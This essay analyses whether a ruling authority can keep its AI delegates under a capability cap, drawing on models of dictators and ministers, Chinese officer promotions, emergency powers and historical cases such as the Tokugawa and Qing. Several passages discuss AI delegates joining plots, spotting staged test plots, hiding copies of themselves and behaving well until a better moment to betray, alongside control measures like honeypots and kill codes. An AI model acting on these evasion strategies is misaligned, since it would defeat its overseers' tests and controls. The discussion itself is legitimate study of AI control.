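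### Whether the centre can do the hard thinking

In an emergency, an authority may need better judgement than any capped delegate has. If the authority is an AI system, it can supply that judgement itself and leave its delegates to carry out the plan. Distance would add little delay, because a signal can cross the Earth and return in a fraction of a second. Some faults, such as a short circuit on a power line, need an even faster response, but a simple automatic switch can deal with those.

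The centre could still run out of attention. Suppose it can manage 100 emergencies at once, and a solar storm causes 400 failures in the world's power grids. It could copy itself to handle the rest, but each copy would be as capable as the centre, and therefore far above the cap. It could avoid making copies by keeping spare computing power and having capped delegates contain the less urgent failures until it was free. Human rulers have a more basic problem, because they may not understand the crisis any better than their delegates do.

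Distance makes central control much harder. A radio signal takes 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are, and over four years to reach the nearest star. The centre can help only if

time before the damage is done > 2 × signal delay + time to decide.

Suppose a settlement on Mars has an hour of air left when the planet is farthest from Earth. A message to the centre on Earth and its reply take 44 minutes, so the centre has 16 minutes to think, which may be plenty for a fast AI system. If a capped delegate on Mars can seal the doors and make the air last a day, the centre also has time to ask questions. The delegate then has to be good at containing damage, but the centre can work out how to repair it.

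Each further exchange adds to the delay. Ten questions and answers would take more than seven hours at that distance, and about 85 years at the nearest star. The centre could save time by sending one plan that covers every possible answer. If each of ten tests had three possible results, the plan would have 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 endings. An AI system could probably write them all, but the plan would fail if a test gave a result that the centre had not thought of.

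### Instructions, a sleeping copy or a capable delegate

NASA already relies on standing instructions for its spacecraft on Mars. About every two years the Sun comes between Earth and Mars, and NASA stops sending commands for about two weeks. During that time the spacecraft carry out simple work that engineers planned beforehand. This doesn't require much intelligence, but a settlement that is losing air can't stop and wait when something unexpected happens, as a rover usually can. An enemy who learned the instructions could also fake the conditions that trigger them.

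The centre could instead leave a dormant copy of itself on Mars. The copy would have the centre's ability and, at first, its goals, so the centre would not have to trust a new design. But the copy would exceed the cap as soon as it woke, and someone would have to decide when to wake it. If the local delegates decided, disloyal ones could wake it early or tamper with it first. The centre could require a code from Earth, but the code might arrive 44 minutes after the call for help, which would be soon enough for an epidemic but too late for many air leaks. Near another star, the code would arrive more than eight years after the call.

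A capable local delegate would already be awake and familiar with the settlement, and could respond to an unforeseen crisis. It would also be the hardest delegate for the centre to supervise. In the rule *g* > *r* × *L*, distance increases the gain *g* from abler delegates, because help from the centre comes too late. Distance also increases the risk *r* of betrayal, because a revolt near the closest star could go on for four years before the centre learned of it.

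The loss *L* might be smaller, since a ruler can lose a colony and remain in power at home. But a colony that broke away with frontier AI would become a foreign rival, and outside competition makes a cap hard to keep. A ruler determined to keep the cap might therefore prefer not to settle other stars.

### Eisenhower's advance orders

American presidents faced a similar problem in the 1950s, because a Soviet attack might have killed the president or cut his communications before he could order a response. In 1957 Dwight Eisenhower approved a policy that let certain senior commanders use nuclear weapons if the country was attacked and there was no time to get a decision from him or his successor. The commanders had detailed instructions by the end of 1959.

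The political scientist Peter Feaver calls this difficulty the always/never dilemma. Leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when they give the order, and never to go off without it. Orders given in advance make a response more certain but make an unauthorised one more likely. In January 1961 the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy warned President Kennedy that a commander who faced a major Soviet military action and could not reach him might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Kennedy kept the advance orders, but his government also began fitting weapons in Europe with locks that opened only with a code. The locks made unauthorised use harder, but they also meant that the weapons could not be used until the code arrived.

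Eisenhower gave his commanders more authority without making them more capable, so his example supports giving emergency powers to delegates with capped abilities better than it supports making delegates more capable. It also concerned a crisis that planners could describe in advance. No commander used the powers, which is mildly reassuring, but the attack they were meant for never came, so nobody knows how well the commanders would have judged it.

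If an authority gave its delegates similar powers, disloyal ones would have a reason to cut the link to the centre, because they would gain power when the link failed. The authority could instead reduce its delegates' powers whenever the link failed, but then an insurgent could jam the signal and leave the settlement unable to defend itself.

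## Whether rulers without foreign enemies still choose capable subordinates

Nobody has ever ruled the whole world, so there is no direct historical evidence of whom a ruler without foreign enemies would appoint. The closest evidence comes from formal models of dictatorship and from China, whose leaders chose generals under serious foreign threat in some years and under much less in others. A ruler with no strong foreign enemies has little to fear from able ministers if they would betray him only for an outsider's bribe, but he may have as much to fear as ever if they want to take his place.

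### What it costs to bribe a minister

Egorov and Sonin's model has three players: a dictator, a vizier (his chief minister) and an enemy who may be strong or weak. The dictator first chooses how competent a vizier to hire. The enemy then offers the vizier a bribe to join a plot. The vizier can't be sure how strong the enemy is, but a competent vizier judges this better. If the plot succeeds, the vizier keeps the bribe, and if it fails, the dictator punishes him, usually with death.

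A simplified version with invented numbers shows why a competent vizier is dangerous. In this version, plots by strong enemies always succeed and plots by weak ones always fail. The vizier loses 100 if he joins a failed plot, and he gains and loses nothing by staying loyal. Half of all enemies are strong, and he judges an enemy's strength correctly 90% of the time. Out of 100 enemies, he recognizes 45 of the 50 strong ones and mistakes 5 of the 50 weak ones for strong. He is therefore right nine times out of ten when he thinks an enemy is strong, so any bribe above about 11 makes the plot worth joining. A vizier who is right only 60% of the time would need a bribe above about 67.

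In general, if *p* is the chance that the enemy is strong and *q* is the vizier's accuracy, a vizier who thinks the enemy is strong will join when

bribe > 100 × (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) / (*p* × *q*).

| Chance that the enemy is strong | Bribe that buys a 60% accurate vizier | Bribe that buys a 90% accurate vizier | Most accurate vizier that a bribe of 50 can't buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67 | 11 | 67% |
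| 10% | 600 | 100 | 95% |
| 1% | 6,600 | 1,100 | 99.5% |

If the enemy can pay 50, a dictator in the first row has to settle for a mediocre vizier or risk betrayal, while one in the second row can safely hire the better vizier. Egorov and Sonin likewise conclude that weak and vulnerable rulers are most likely to sacrifice competence, which implies that a secure ruler can more safely hire abler subordinates.

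A more secure ruler can safely hire a more competent vizier, but there is still a limit. Even in the bottom row, where a strong enemy appears only 1% of the time, a vizier who was right 99.9% of the time would join a plot for a bribe of about 10, because he would hardly ever back a losing one. No human minister judges plots that well, but a very capable AI delegate might. The ruler could still decide to hire it, since the added risk of overthrow can't exceed 1%.

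Harsher punishment helps less than it seems to because, as Egorov and Sonin point out, a dictator can punish only if he survives. Doubling the penalty for a failed plot doubles every bribe in the table, but the vizier most confident of success still requires the smallest bribe.

In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), Sonin called this a "toy model" and compared it to the simple models of the atom in school physics. Such a model can explain why a ruler might prefer a mediocre minister, but it can't predict how mediocre the minister would be.

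### When the minister wants to rule

The threat in Egorov and Sonin's model comes from a third party. A world authority might defeat every such party and still have to worry about its own delegates. In *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, Gehlbach previews a model built with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja in which the agent himself may try to seize power. If he succeeds, he faces the same problem with his own agents.

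Gehlbach and his colleagues find that a ruler's choice of deputy depends heavily on his own competence. An incompetent ruler can't count on winning a struggle with a deputy, so he may do without one. Idi Amin, who ruled Uganda for eight years, had no regular right-hand man and often served as his own defence minister. Most dictators who do hire a deputy avoid both the least and the most able candidates, as Stalin did in choosing Vyacheslav Molotov. A very competent ruler can choose someone more able. Kemal Atatürk relied for most of his time in power on İsmet İnönü, a gifted diplomat and strategist who later succeeded him as president of Turkey. Gehlbach regards such partnerships as rare.

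This supports a relative cap on subordinates' ability more than an absolute one, because a more capable ruler can safely employ more capable subordinates. An AI ruler that improved itself could employ better subordinates, as Atatürk could. A human ruler might be closer to Amin, because they could not expect to win a conflict with a subordinate much more capable than any person.

In the model, a subordinate also has more reason to seize power when holding it brings larger rewards, and the ruler is then more likely to govern without a deputy. This is a reason for a world ruler to be unusually cautious, since a subordinate who overthrew a world government would control the whole world.

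*The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) explains why able subordinates may be less loyal even if no one bribes them and they don't want power for themselves. A subordinate decides how much to do to keep the dictator in power, and also has another job, such as running economic policy. An able subordinate has better prospects if the dictator falls, so he has less reason to protect him. Consistent with this, Adam Scharpf and Christian Gläßel found that the least capable officers in Argentina's dictatorship tended to join the secret police, where their poor prospects elsewhere helped to keep them loyal.

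When a single authority rules the world, no foreign employer can offer its subordinates a better job, but a successor government might keep them on. For example, an AI system that runs the power grid well would be useful to almost anyone who took over.

### How China's leaders chose their generals

These models make predictions about rulers under threat, and some of them can be tested on China's army. Mattingly (2022) collected the careers of 1,231 senior officers, with more than 10,000 appointments, for *How the Party Commands the Gun*. Loyalty is hard to observe, so Mattingly checked whether an officer had served in the same military region as a future top leader while that leader held a post there. The main measures of competence were education and combat experience.

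Chinese leaders generally wanted officers who were both connected to them and capable. Among 674 officers from 1978 to 2019, those with a career tie to a top leader were 19 percentage points more likely to reach the Communist Party's Central Committee, which has about 200 members and helps choose the leadership. Officers who had trained at a college or military academy were 13 points more likely to reach it, and those with combat experience were 31 points more likely.

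The balance shifted with the kind of threat. The share of generals on the Central Committee with ties to a top leader was 39% around the protests and leadership splits of the late 1980s and the struggle with the politician Bo Xilai in 2012, compared with 21% at other times. The share who had fought in Vietnam was 23% around the tensions with the United States over Taiwan in the late 1990s, compared with 6% at other times. Mattingly argues that troops need little skill to suppress unarmed protesters but have to be willing to do it, whereas a war against a major power requires good officers.

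Mattingly's 2024 version covers 1,295 officers and more than 12,000 appointments. It uses a stricter method, following each officer over time to test whether his chances of promotion improved when someone he had served with became head of the army. Mattingly counts 1990–93 and 2012–15 as years of domestic threat, and 2000–02 as years of foreign threat. A tie to the current chief raised the chance of promotion by 13 percentage points more in the years of domestic threat than in other years. The advantage from combat experience was 7 points larger in the years of foreign threat.

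Other researchers have reproduced these numbers but disagree about how far to trust them. Jetter and Swasito (2024), in *A Comment on "How the Party Commands the Gun"*, replaced the years Mattingly had chosen as domestic-threat years with definitions drawn from other data. This changed the size of the domestic result and sometimes its direction. The foreign result also varied in size but kept its direction more consistently. Mattingly (2024), in *Response to Jetter and Swasito (2024)*, questioned the quality of the new data and whether they measured the right thing, and argued that coding a threat requires detailed knowledge of the country.

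*The asymmetric trade-off in Chinese officer promotion* (2026) kept Mattingly's definitions and found nearly the opposite pattern of strong and weak results. The domestic result survived most of the paper's tests but came mainly from the years after the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. The estimate was 20 points for those years alone and 7 points for 2012–15 alone, and the latter could easily be chance. The foreign result was much more fragile, because moving the three-year window by one year in either direction reduced the estimate to about 5 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

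The foreign result could also be due to timing. Officers who had fought Vietnam in 1979 and the 1980s were becoming senior enough for top posts at about the time tensions with the United States rose, so more veterans might have won promotion then even without a foreign threat.

The dispute is hard to resolve because the thousands of appointments cover only two episodes of domestic threat and one of foreign threat. There is reasonably good evidence that Chinese leaders favoured familiar officers after Tiananmen, but much weaker evidence that foreign danger made them choose more experienced ones.

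Familiarity was also an unreliable sign of loyalty or good conduct. In an interview for Lee's *How Xi commands the guns*, Mattingly named He Weidong, then a vice-chairman of the commission that runs the army, as someone Xi Jinping had served alongside before promoting him. In October 2025 the defence ministry announced that He and eight other generals had been expelled from the party and the army. According to Tang's *Cronyism and Failed Promotions* (2025), the case centred on mismanaged appointments and alleged job-related crimes, and many of the nine had served in the same area.

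Rulers can also keep able people but limit which positions they hold. *Networks of coercion* (Jost and Mattingly, 2025) maps ties between China's civilian and military elites from 1927 to 2014. Civilians with strong ties to the army were more likely to reach the Central Committee but less likely to reach the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top, where they could have challenged the leader. This worked like a limit on permission rather than capability, because the leader gained the support of well-connected people but denied them the positions from which they could do the most harm.

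### Whether an enemy makes guards more loyal

An army strong enough to protect a government is also strong enough to overthrow it, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. On the usual account, rulers weaken their armies to prevent coups, but accept the risk of a more competent army when a strong threat makes one necessary.

McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that this account overlooks that officers who overthrow the government still have to deal with its enemy. A stronger enemy makes a coup less attractive, so the army may be most loyal when the ruler needs it most.

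Suppose, with invented numbers, that ruling the country is worth 100 to the army, serving the present ruler is worth 40, and a coup would succeed 60% of the time. With no foreign enemy, attempting a coup is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60, which is more than 40, so the army revolts. If there is an enemy that a united army would defeat 90% of the time, but that an army divided by a coup would defeat only half the time, loyalty is worth 0.9 × 40 = 36 and a coup is worth 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 = 30, so the army stays loyal. This result depends on the coup weakening the army. If it didn't, the enemy would reduce both values by the same proportion and the army would still revolt.

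McMahon and Slantchev cite two studies that found coups less likely during wars and even during international crises. This finding fits their argument, but rulers who fear a coup may try harder to stay out of wars, which would produce the same pattern.

Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, also objects to the usual account, arguing that an army can betray a ruler without attempting a coup, by failing to stop a popular uprising or rebellion. Competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so they have little reason to fight for the old ruler. On this view, a ruler facing a strong rebel movement won't necessarily benefit from a competent army, because the army may stand aside.

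The two arguments lead to nearly opposite conclusions about a ruler without outside rivals. In McMahon and Slantchev's argument, the guards of such a ruler have one less reason to stay loyal. In Paine's, a ruler who has also eliminated any serious rebel movement has less to fear from competent guards, because nobody is left for them to let in.

Sharing power is another way to make strong guards safer. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, find that regimes founded by rebels are usually very durable. They argue that rebel leaders have to give their commanders real control to win the war, and that years of fighting together make later promises to share power believable. A world authority could also share power with its AI delegates, but this would give away some of the control that the limits on them were meant to protect.

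### A ruler with no outside rival

The best-documented reason for rulers to prefer competence over loyalty is the danger of losing to a foreign army, which a single world ruler wouldn't face. Mattingly's evidence for the effect of foreign threats may be fragile, but it at least points in the expected direction. A world ruler would still want able subordinates to run the economy or fight armed insurgents. Mattingly limits the argument about loyal but less skilled officers to governments that face no armed rebellion, since fighting a rebellion requires a capable army.

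A ruler without foreign enemies can still be insecure in Egorov and Sonin's sense. Foreign powers directly caused fewer than 5% of the breakdowns of autocratic regimes after the Second World War, according to figures Mattingly cites. Coups by other members of the elite caused 35%, and mass revolts 25%. Lost wars also bring down rulers indirectly, but most of the threats were domestic, and a world government would still face them.

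How much of that danger would remain depends on what the subordinates want. If they would betray the authority only for someone else, it could hire more capable ones as its enemies became weaker, because fewer plots would be worth joining. If they would take power for themselves, the absence of a foreign enemy would not make the authority safer. It might even encourage them, since they would have nobody to fight after they won. An authority that caps its AI delegates mainly fears that they would take power for themselves, so the models give it more reason to keep the cap than to lift it.

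### How AI delegates differ from ministers

A ruler can copy an AI delegate, erase its memory and, to a limited extent, read its thoughts. None of this is possible with a human minister, and the difference could considerably change the results of these models of rulers and ministers.

For example, an authority could stage fake plots to see who joins them. A minister would soon become suspicious, but the authority can reset a delegate after each test, or test a thousand copies at once. If half of real plotters are strong and the authority stages 49 fake plots for every real one, only 1 offer in 100 comes from a strong enemy. In the simplified model, a delegate with 90% accuracy would then want a bribe of 1,100 instead of 11, even though the authority's real enemies are no weaker.

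This protection fails if the delegate can tell a fake plot from a real one, which is more likely if it is more capable than its testers. In the simplified model, a delegate that could tell them apart with 99.9% accuracy would again join a plot for about 10.

Copying could also make punishment a weaker deterrent. Execution deters a vizier because he has only one life, but a delegate with a million copies might lose little if the authority deleted one of them. If it lost 1 instead of 100 from a failed plot, every bribe in the table would be a hundredth as large. The authority could restore the deterrent by deleting all the copies whenever one betrayed it, but it would then lose its whole workforce each time.

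A ruler could even arrange for disloyal delegates to be punished after the ruler's overthrow, which Egorov and Sonin's dictator can't do. The ruler could build delegates that shut down unless the ruler regularly sent them a secret code. A delegate that helped to overthrow the ruler would then stop working, unless the plotters had obtained the code first. But all the delegates would also shut down if the ruler died in an accident, including those that ran the power grid.

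## Whether limits lifted in an emergency come back

An authority that lifts its cap in an emergency will probably intend to restore it afterwards. Economists and lawyers have long argued about whether governments give up emergency powers once a crisis ends. Several rulers have also let subordinates grow stronger during a crisis and then tried to weaken them again.

### Higgs's ratchet

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that governments usually give back only part of what they gain in a crisis. He found that the US government grew suddenly during the world wars and the Great Depression, then shrank, but stayed larger than it would have been without them. He called this the ratchet effect. Hall and Yonk (2025), in *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect*, still consider it a simple and elegant explanation of how the US government expanded.

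Higgs compares the level after a crisis with the level that normal growth would have produced. Suppose a relative cap allows delegates a score of 60 and would normally rise to 65 over five years as the centre improves. The authority raises it to 90 in an emergency, then lowers it to 75 by the end of the five years. Five of the 15 extra points would have come anyway. The other 10 count as a ratchet only if the cap stays above its old path for a long time.

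Higgs attributes the ratchet partly to offices and interests that a crisis creates and that outlast it. The Mercatus Center's *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* attributes it to opportunists inside and outside government who use the crisis to obtain new agencies, staff, laws and court rulings. In his Econlib encyclopedia entry, Higgs gives the example of New York City's rent controls, which date from the Second World War.

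Higgs did not think these interests were a full explanation, because voters could have objected and often didn't. He argued that crises also change what people believe. Americans who lived under wartime economic controls saw that elections still took place and decided the warnings about controls had been exaggerated. Officials got better at running the controls. Governments also hid much of the cost, for example by conscripting soldiers instead of paying them enough to volunteer.

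Something similar could happen to an authority that lifted its cap. People would see a more capable delegate restore the power supply, but if it didn't betray them, they would see no sign of the risk they had taken.

### Doubts about a general ratchet

In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule doubt that emergencies generally increase executive power permanently. They object that the theory identifies no mechanism that lets the executive's powers rise but stops them from falling. It also assumes that people agree to emergency measures without foreseeing that the measures will last. They think long-term changes in technology and population better explain the growth of executive power, and they point out that individual rights have grown too.

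They also argue that a lasting change is not necessarily a mistake. In a later reply to a critic, Posner and Vermeule (2004) suggest that mainstream support for stricter security may simply come from people reassessing the harms involved. If an attack shows that a danger is greater than people thought, they have a good reason to keep some of the new measures. Vermeule (2008) accepts that executives usually gain authority in emergencies, but asks whether they gain more than rational legislators would give them. He finds pressures in both directions, since political opponents try to limit the transfer.

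Higgs does propose a mechanism, so the better objection is that it may not work in only one direction. Agencies also defend their budgets in peacetime, and a bad experience with emergency controls could turn people against such controls.

Sweden is another problem for Higgs. Econlib (2014) quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who observes that Sweden avoided both world wars and had a fairly mild depression, but has one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. The figures in Higgs's own encyclopedia entry support both men:

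| Government spending, % of GDP | Sweden | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 10.4 | 12.7 | 7.5 |
| 1920 | 10.9 | 26.2 | 12.1 |
| 1937 | 16.5 | 30.0 | 19.7 |
| 1960 | 31.0 | 32.2 | 27.0 |
| 1980 | 60.1 | 43.0 | 31.4 |

Government spending as a share of the economy doubled in Britain across the First World War and never fell back, while in neutral Sweden it hardly moved. But Sweden had nearly caught up by 1960 and was far ahead by 1980. War seems to explain the timing of the British government's growth better than its eventual size. Similarly, a cap on AI that rose after an emergency might have risen later without one.

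### What happened after 850 emergencies

Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, economists who study constitutions, examined 850 states of emergency around the world in *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?* (2024). They measured how long each country took to regain its earlier quality of institutions and protection of civil liberties. Many countries recovered very quickly, but others took a very long time, and some may never have recovered in practice. Recovery was slower where the constitution gave the executive more power during an emergency.

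This is evidence that limits lifted in an emergency do not always stay lifted, but it suggests that recovery is slower when the temporary powers are larger. The link may not be causal, because countries whose constitutions give presidents sweeping emergency powers may differ in other ways that slow recovery. The study measures rights and institutions, so it provides little direct evidence on whether a government would dismiss more capable subordinates.

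Extra emergency powers do not seem to have made governments better at handling disasters. In a separate study of up to 122 countries from 1990 to 2011, Bjørnskov and Voigt scored each constitution on how easily the government could declare an emergency and what it could then do, such as suspend rights or dissolve parliament. Natural disasters killed more people where the constitution gave the government more emergency powers, even after allowing for the number of people affected. More capable delegates might still help, because legal powers such as censorship do not improve a government's ability to rescue people.

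Governments also break the rules that are supposed to end an emergency. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, by Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, classified 115 of 853 declarations, or about 13%, as unlawful. A declaration counted as unlawful if the government ignored the procedure for making it, exceeded its emergency powers or let it run past the maximum term. Autocracies were more likely to break the rules, and so were governments responding to political turmoil rather than natural disasters. But during the pandemic, unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely among democracies, according to *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026). A democratic central authority might therefore still fail to restore a cap on time.

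The effects of an emergency can also outlast its formal end. After a failed coup in July 2016, President Erdoğan of Turkey declared a state of emergency that was due to last three months but lasted two years. According to *State of Emergency*, by Bjørnskov and Voigt, he used it to dismiss more than 100,000 public employees and change the constitution to give the president more power. In other cases, the emergency itself stays in force after its cause has gone. President Truman declared one in 1950 over Korea. According to Good Authority, it later served to justify sending troops to Vietnam and remained in force until 1976.

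*Permanent Emergency*, a 2026 article on constitutional design, blames constitutions that devote far more attention to how emergencies begin than to how they end. An authority could avoid that mistake by deciding in advance when the cap returns and who checks that it has. But those people also need enough power to enforce the rule, which was a serious difficulty in several historical cases.

### Four rulers who let subordinates grow stronger

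None of these rulers governed the world, and they lifted different kinds of limits. The shoguns, for example, limited their lords' strength, while Rome mainly limited what its officials could do and for how long.

| Ruler | Limit | Crisis that lifted it | Whether it returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokugawa shoguns, Japan | Few castles, no large ships, required residence in Edo | American fleet, 1853 | No, and an attempt in 1864 failed |
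| Qing dynasty, China | No large armies loyal to provincial leaders | Taiping Rebellion, 1850–64 | Partly |
| Roman Republic | No one-man rule, except by a short-term dictator | Wars and civil unrest | Usually, until 82 BC |
| Stalin, Soviet Union | Exclusion of officers he distrusted | Soviet setbacks in Finland, then the German invasion of 1941 | Partly, for some leading generals |

The Japanese case is the closest to a capability cap. The Tokugawa shoguns, military rulers based in Edo (now Tokyo), had to control about 260 lords with their own armed followers, according to a textbook from Macmillan. CCCOnline's *From the Edo Period to Meiji Restoration in Japan* lists the limits they imposed. Each lord could have only one castle and a restricted number of troops, could not build ocean-going ships, and had to live in Edo every other year. The lords' families stayed there permanently, in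 effect as hostages.

Commodore Perry's American warships arrived in Japan in July 1853. Japan lifted its ban on large ships only about three months later, on the fifteenth day of the ninth month in the Japanese calendar, according to Samurai Archives. Some advisers wanted to go further. One letter translated by MIT Visualizing Cultures proposed building steamships and powerful warships and having Dutchmen run them until the Japanese had learned how.

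The shogunate kept the residence rule for another nine years. In 1854 an adviser proposed relaxing it so that lords could spend more on coastal defence, according to Honjo's *The Last Fifteen Years of the Tokugawa Shogunate*. The government refused to alter what it regarded as ancestral law. In 1862 it gave in, requiring a visit of only 100 days every three years and letting the lords' wives and children go home. In 1864 it ordered the families back to Edo, but very few went.

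By then the shogunate could not force them to return. It had relaxed the rule partly because it feared that lords would soon break it anyway, so its weakness was both a cause and a result of the change. Honjo also emphasises the lords' debts and the growing power of merchants, which had been undermining the old order long before Perry arrived. The 1862 reform probably hastened a collapse that had already begun.

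History Skills' *Commodore Perry and the end of Japan's isolation* describes how forces loyal to the emperor defeated the shogunate in 1868. The domains of Satsuma and Chōshū led them, and Chōshū had already beaten back a shogunal army in 1866 with the help of imported rifles. The end of the ship ban probably mattered less than those rifles, since the shogunate still had Japan's strongest navy when it fell. But the lords could buy modern weapons much more easily once the ports were open and fewer officials in Edo could watch them.

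In China, the Taiping rebels captured Nanjing in 1853, and the Qing dynasty's regular armies could not defeat them. The court let Zeng Guofan, a civil official at home in Hunan, build a new army whose officers recruited their own men and owed their positions to him. By the time it retook Nanjing in 1864, Zeng commanded roughly 120,000 troops. He could perhaps have challenged the dynasty, but he soon disbanded much of the army.

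Some of what the emergency had created outlasted it. Li Hongzhang, Zeng's protégé, kept a similar army and used it against other rebels. Provinces also kept the lijin, a tax on goods in transit that officials had introduced to pay for the war. It lasted until 1931, almost twenty years after the dynasty fell.

Historians disagree about how the new armies affected the Qing. Franz Michael argued that they began shifting power to the provinces, which eventually led to the warlords of the twentieth century. Kwang-Ching Liu replied that the court still appointed and moved governors, and Edward McCord traced the warlords mainly to the political conflicts after the 1911 revolution. If Liu and McCord are right, the Qing got most of their control back. They still depended heavily on Zeng's willingness to give up his army.

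From about 500 to 202 BC, Rome gave dictators emergency power for a particular task and for at most six months. They usually stepped down on time or early. Cincinnatus supposedly finished a war and resigned in about two weeks. Much of this record was written centuries later, so the details are uncertain, but there is no good evidence that any of these dictators kept power by force.

After 202 BC nobody held the dictatorship in the traditional way. Sulla took it in 82 BC, with no fixed term, after capturing Rome with his own army. He resigned, though historians disagree about exactly when. Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC, and senators killed him soon afterwards. Many historians regard these dictatorships as a new office under an old name. The important change was probably in the army. Sulla's soldiers depended on him for pay and land, whereas early dictators had led citizens who expected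 to go home after the campaign.

Stalin began bringing back purged officers before Germany invaded in June 1941, not only afterward, as the usual story suggests. He had removed roughly 35,000 army officers in 1937 and 1938, and about 11,000 were back by 1940. Konstantin Rokossovsky, later one of the leading Soviet commanders, left prison in March 1940. Stalin released others after the invasion, including General Kirill Meretskov. But even this extreme emergency lifted the limit only for some people. In October 1941, with German troops approaching Moscow, Stalin's police shot a group of senior officers that included former heads of the air force.

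Historians also disagree about how much the purge had weakened the army. Roger Reese argues that the army's rapid expansion did more than the purge to create the shortage of trained officers. After the war, Stalin sent Georgy Zhukov, his most famous general, to a provincial command and imprisoned the head of the air force, but he did not repeat the mass purge. He could reimpose limits on individuals because he had kept control of the police, who did not depend on the generals.

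Four famous cases can't show how often limits return, but they suggest that it depends more on the balance of power at the end of a crisis than on what the ruler intended at the start. Stalin could still punish his generals, but the shogun could not get the lords' families to come back.

### The emergencies that remain

A singleton would still face epidemics, solar storms, industrial accidents, rebellions and attempted coups, though not a foreign fleet like Perry's. Tokugawa Japan is encouraging here because its limits on the lords survived a large rebellion in 1637–38 and severe famines in the 1780s and 1830s. They then began to fail within months of a foreign threat.

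But warships and extra castles would have done little for starving farmers, so those famines gave the shoguns hardly any reason to lift the limits. More capable AI delegates could help with almost any disaster, so an authority that capped their capability would face pressure to lift the cap in many crises, including kinds that gave the shoguns little reason to lift theirs.

Natural disasters can also help someone seize power. *State of Emergency* describes how Rafael Trujillo, the new president of the Dominican Republic, used a hurricane in 1930 as a pretext to impose martial law, levy emergency taxes and seize bank accounts. He then ruled for decades. In a singleton, an official who wanted stronger delegates for his own purposes could use a flood as a pretext to get them.

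A rebellion by AI delegates would be the most dangerous reason to lift the cap. The authority might need more capable systems to defeat the rebels, as the Qing needed Zeng's army. It would be trusting those systems just after other delegates had betrayed it, with little time to test them.

Even an authority that usually restores the cap after an emergency may fail to do so at some point over a long period. Suppose an emergency lifts the cap every fifty years and the authority has a 90% chance of restoring it each time. The chance that it does so after all twenty emergencies in a thousand years is only about 12%. After a failure, the authority could still restore the cap later, unless a disloyal delegate used the delay to take power.

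### Whether AI delegates are easier to reduce than armies

Dismissing an AI delegate is much simpler than disbanding an army. Zeng's soldiers needed pay and work after they were disbanded, and many joined secret societies, but a deleted model has no such needs and can't join another group. The shogun also had no way to remove the lords' knowledge of modern rifles, whereas an authority that keeps its old capped delegates in storage can restore them exactly as they were.

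Deletion works only if the authority finds every copy. A faction could hide one, or the delegate could copy itself to a computer that nobody is watching. The authority could reduce this danger by running the delegate on a few isolated machines, though the delegate could then help in fewer places at once.

The authority may also have come to depend on the delegate. Suppose a solar storm damages the world's power grids, and an uncapped delegate repairs them with a new control method that capped delegates can't operate. Shutting down the uncapped delegate would then require rebuilding the old controls.

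The figures used earlier show how this could delay the cap's return. In normal times, abler delegates bring a gain of 0.5 a year and an expected loss of 1, for a net loss of 0.5 a year. If rebuilding the grid's old controls costs 0.8, an authority that looks one year ahead will keep the system, because 0.8 is more than 0.5. It will make the same choice every year. An authority that looks two years ahead will remove the system, because doing so avoids a net loss of 1.0, which is more than 0.8. Patience therefore protects against this kind of ratchet, unless the cost of rebuilding grows as more of the economy comes to rely on the new controls.

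The delegate's discoveries would remain after it was deleted, much as the lijin tax outlasted the army it had paid for. The authority would want to keep a vaccine, which would not weaken the cap. But if the delegate found a cheaper way to train AI, a faction could use that method to build a forbidden system long after the emergency. The authority could try to keep the method secret or limit everyone's computing power, but it would have to do so for as long as the cap lasted.

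Officials would also learn from the emergency, as Americans did from wartime controls in Higgs's account. If the uncapped system had worked for a year without betraying anyone, they might reasonably think it safer. How much safer depends on how likely a disloyal system would have been to act during that year. Suppose they first thought there was a 10% chance that the system was disloyal. If a disloyal system would have had a 50% chance of acting that year, its good behaviour lowers their estimate to about 5%. If that chance was only 5%, because a disloyal system would have preferred to wait for a better moment, their estimate falls only to about 9.5%.

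Keeping the system could be a sensible response to new evidence, in line with Posner and Vermeule's point about recalculating costs. But even a disloyal delegate has strong reason to behave well in its first emergency, and a more capable one is more likely to realise this.

An authority that wanted the cap to return could set the uncapped system to shut down on a fixed date unless officials who had not used it voted to extend its work. It could also switch the system off for a few hours each week during the emergency to test whether capped delegates could manage without it. And it could reject any repair that those delegates could not maintain. All these precautions would slow the response, so the officials in charge would be tempted to drop them when the crisis was at its worst.

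## Whether the running cost of a limit wears it down

Even if an authority never faces an emergency, limiting the capability of its AI subordinates reduces its output every year, because they do some work badly and some not at all. How much pressure this creates to relax the limit depends on whether the limit causes a one-time drop in output or slows growth, and on how patient the authority is.

### Lost output and lost growth

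Suppose an economy with uncapped delegates would grow 5% a year. A cap might make all work 10% less efficient without changing the growth rate. The economy would then be 10% smaller than it could have been, both now and in a hundred years, which puts it about two years behind.

A cap that slowed research might instead reduce growth to 4% a year. For the first eleven years this would cost less than the 10% loss, but the gap would keep widening. After a century, the economy growing 5% a year would be 2.6 times as large as the other:

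1.05<sup>100</sup> / 1.04<sup>100</sup> = 131.5 / 50.5 = 2.6.

Capping delegates that do routine work mostly causes the first kind of loss, and capping those that do research causes the second. The second could be large, since in Sytsma's model for RAND, economies with AI agents grew an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster than economies without them.

The temptation to lift the cap doesn't necessarily grow with the gap in wealth. Lifting it after a century would raise the authority's growth rate to 5%, just as lifting it in the first year would have, but it would not immediately make the authority 2.6 times as rich.

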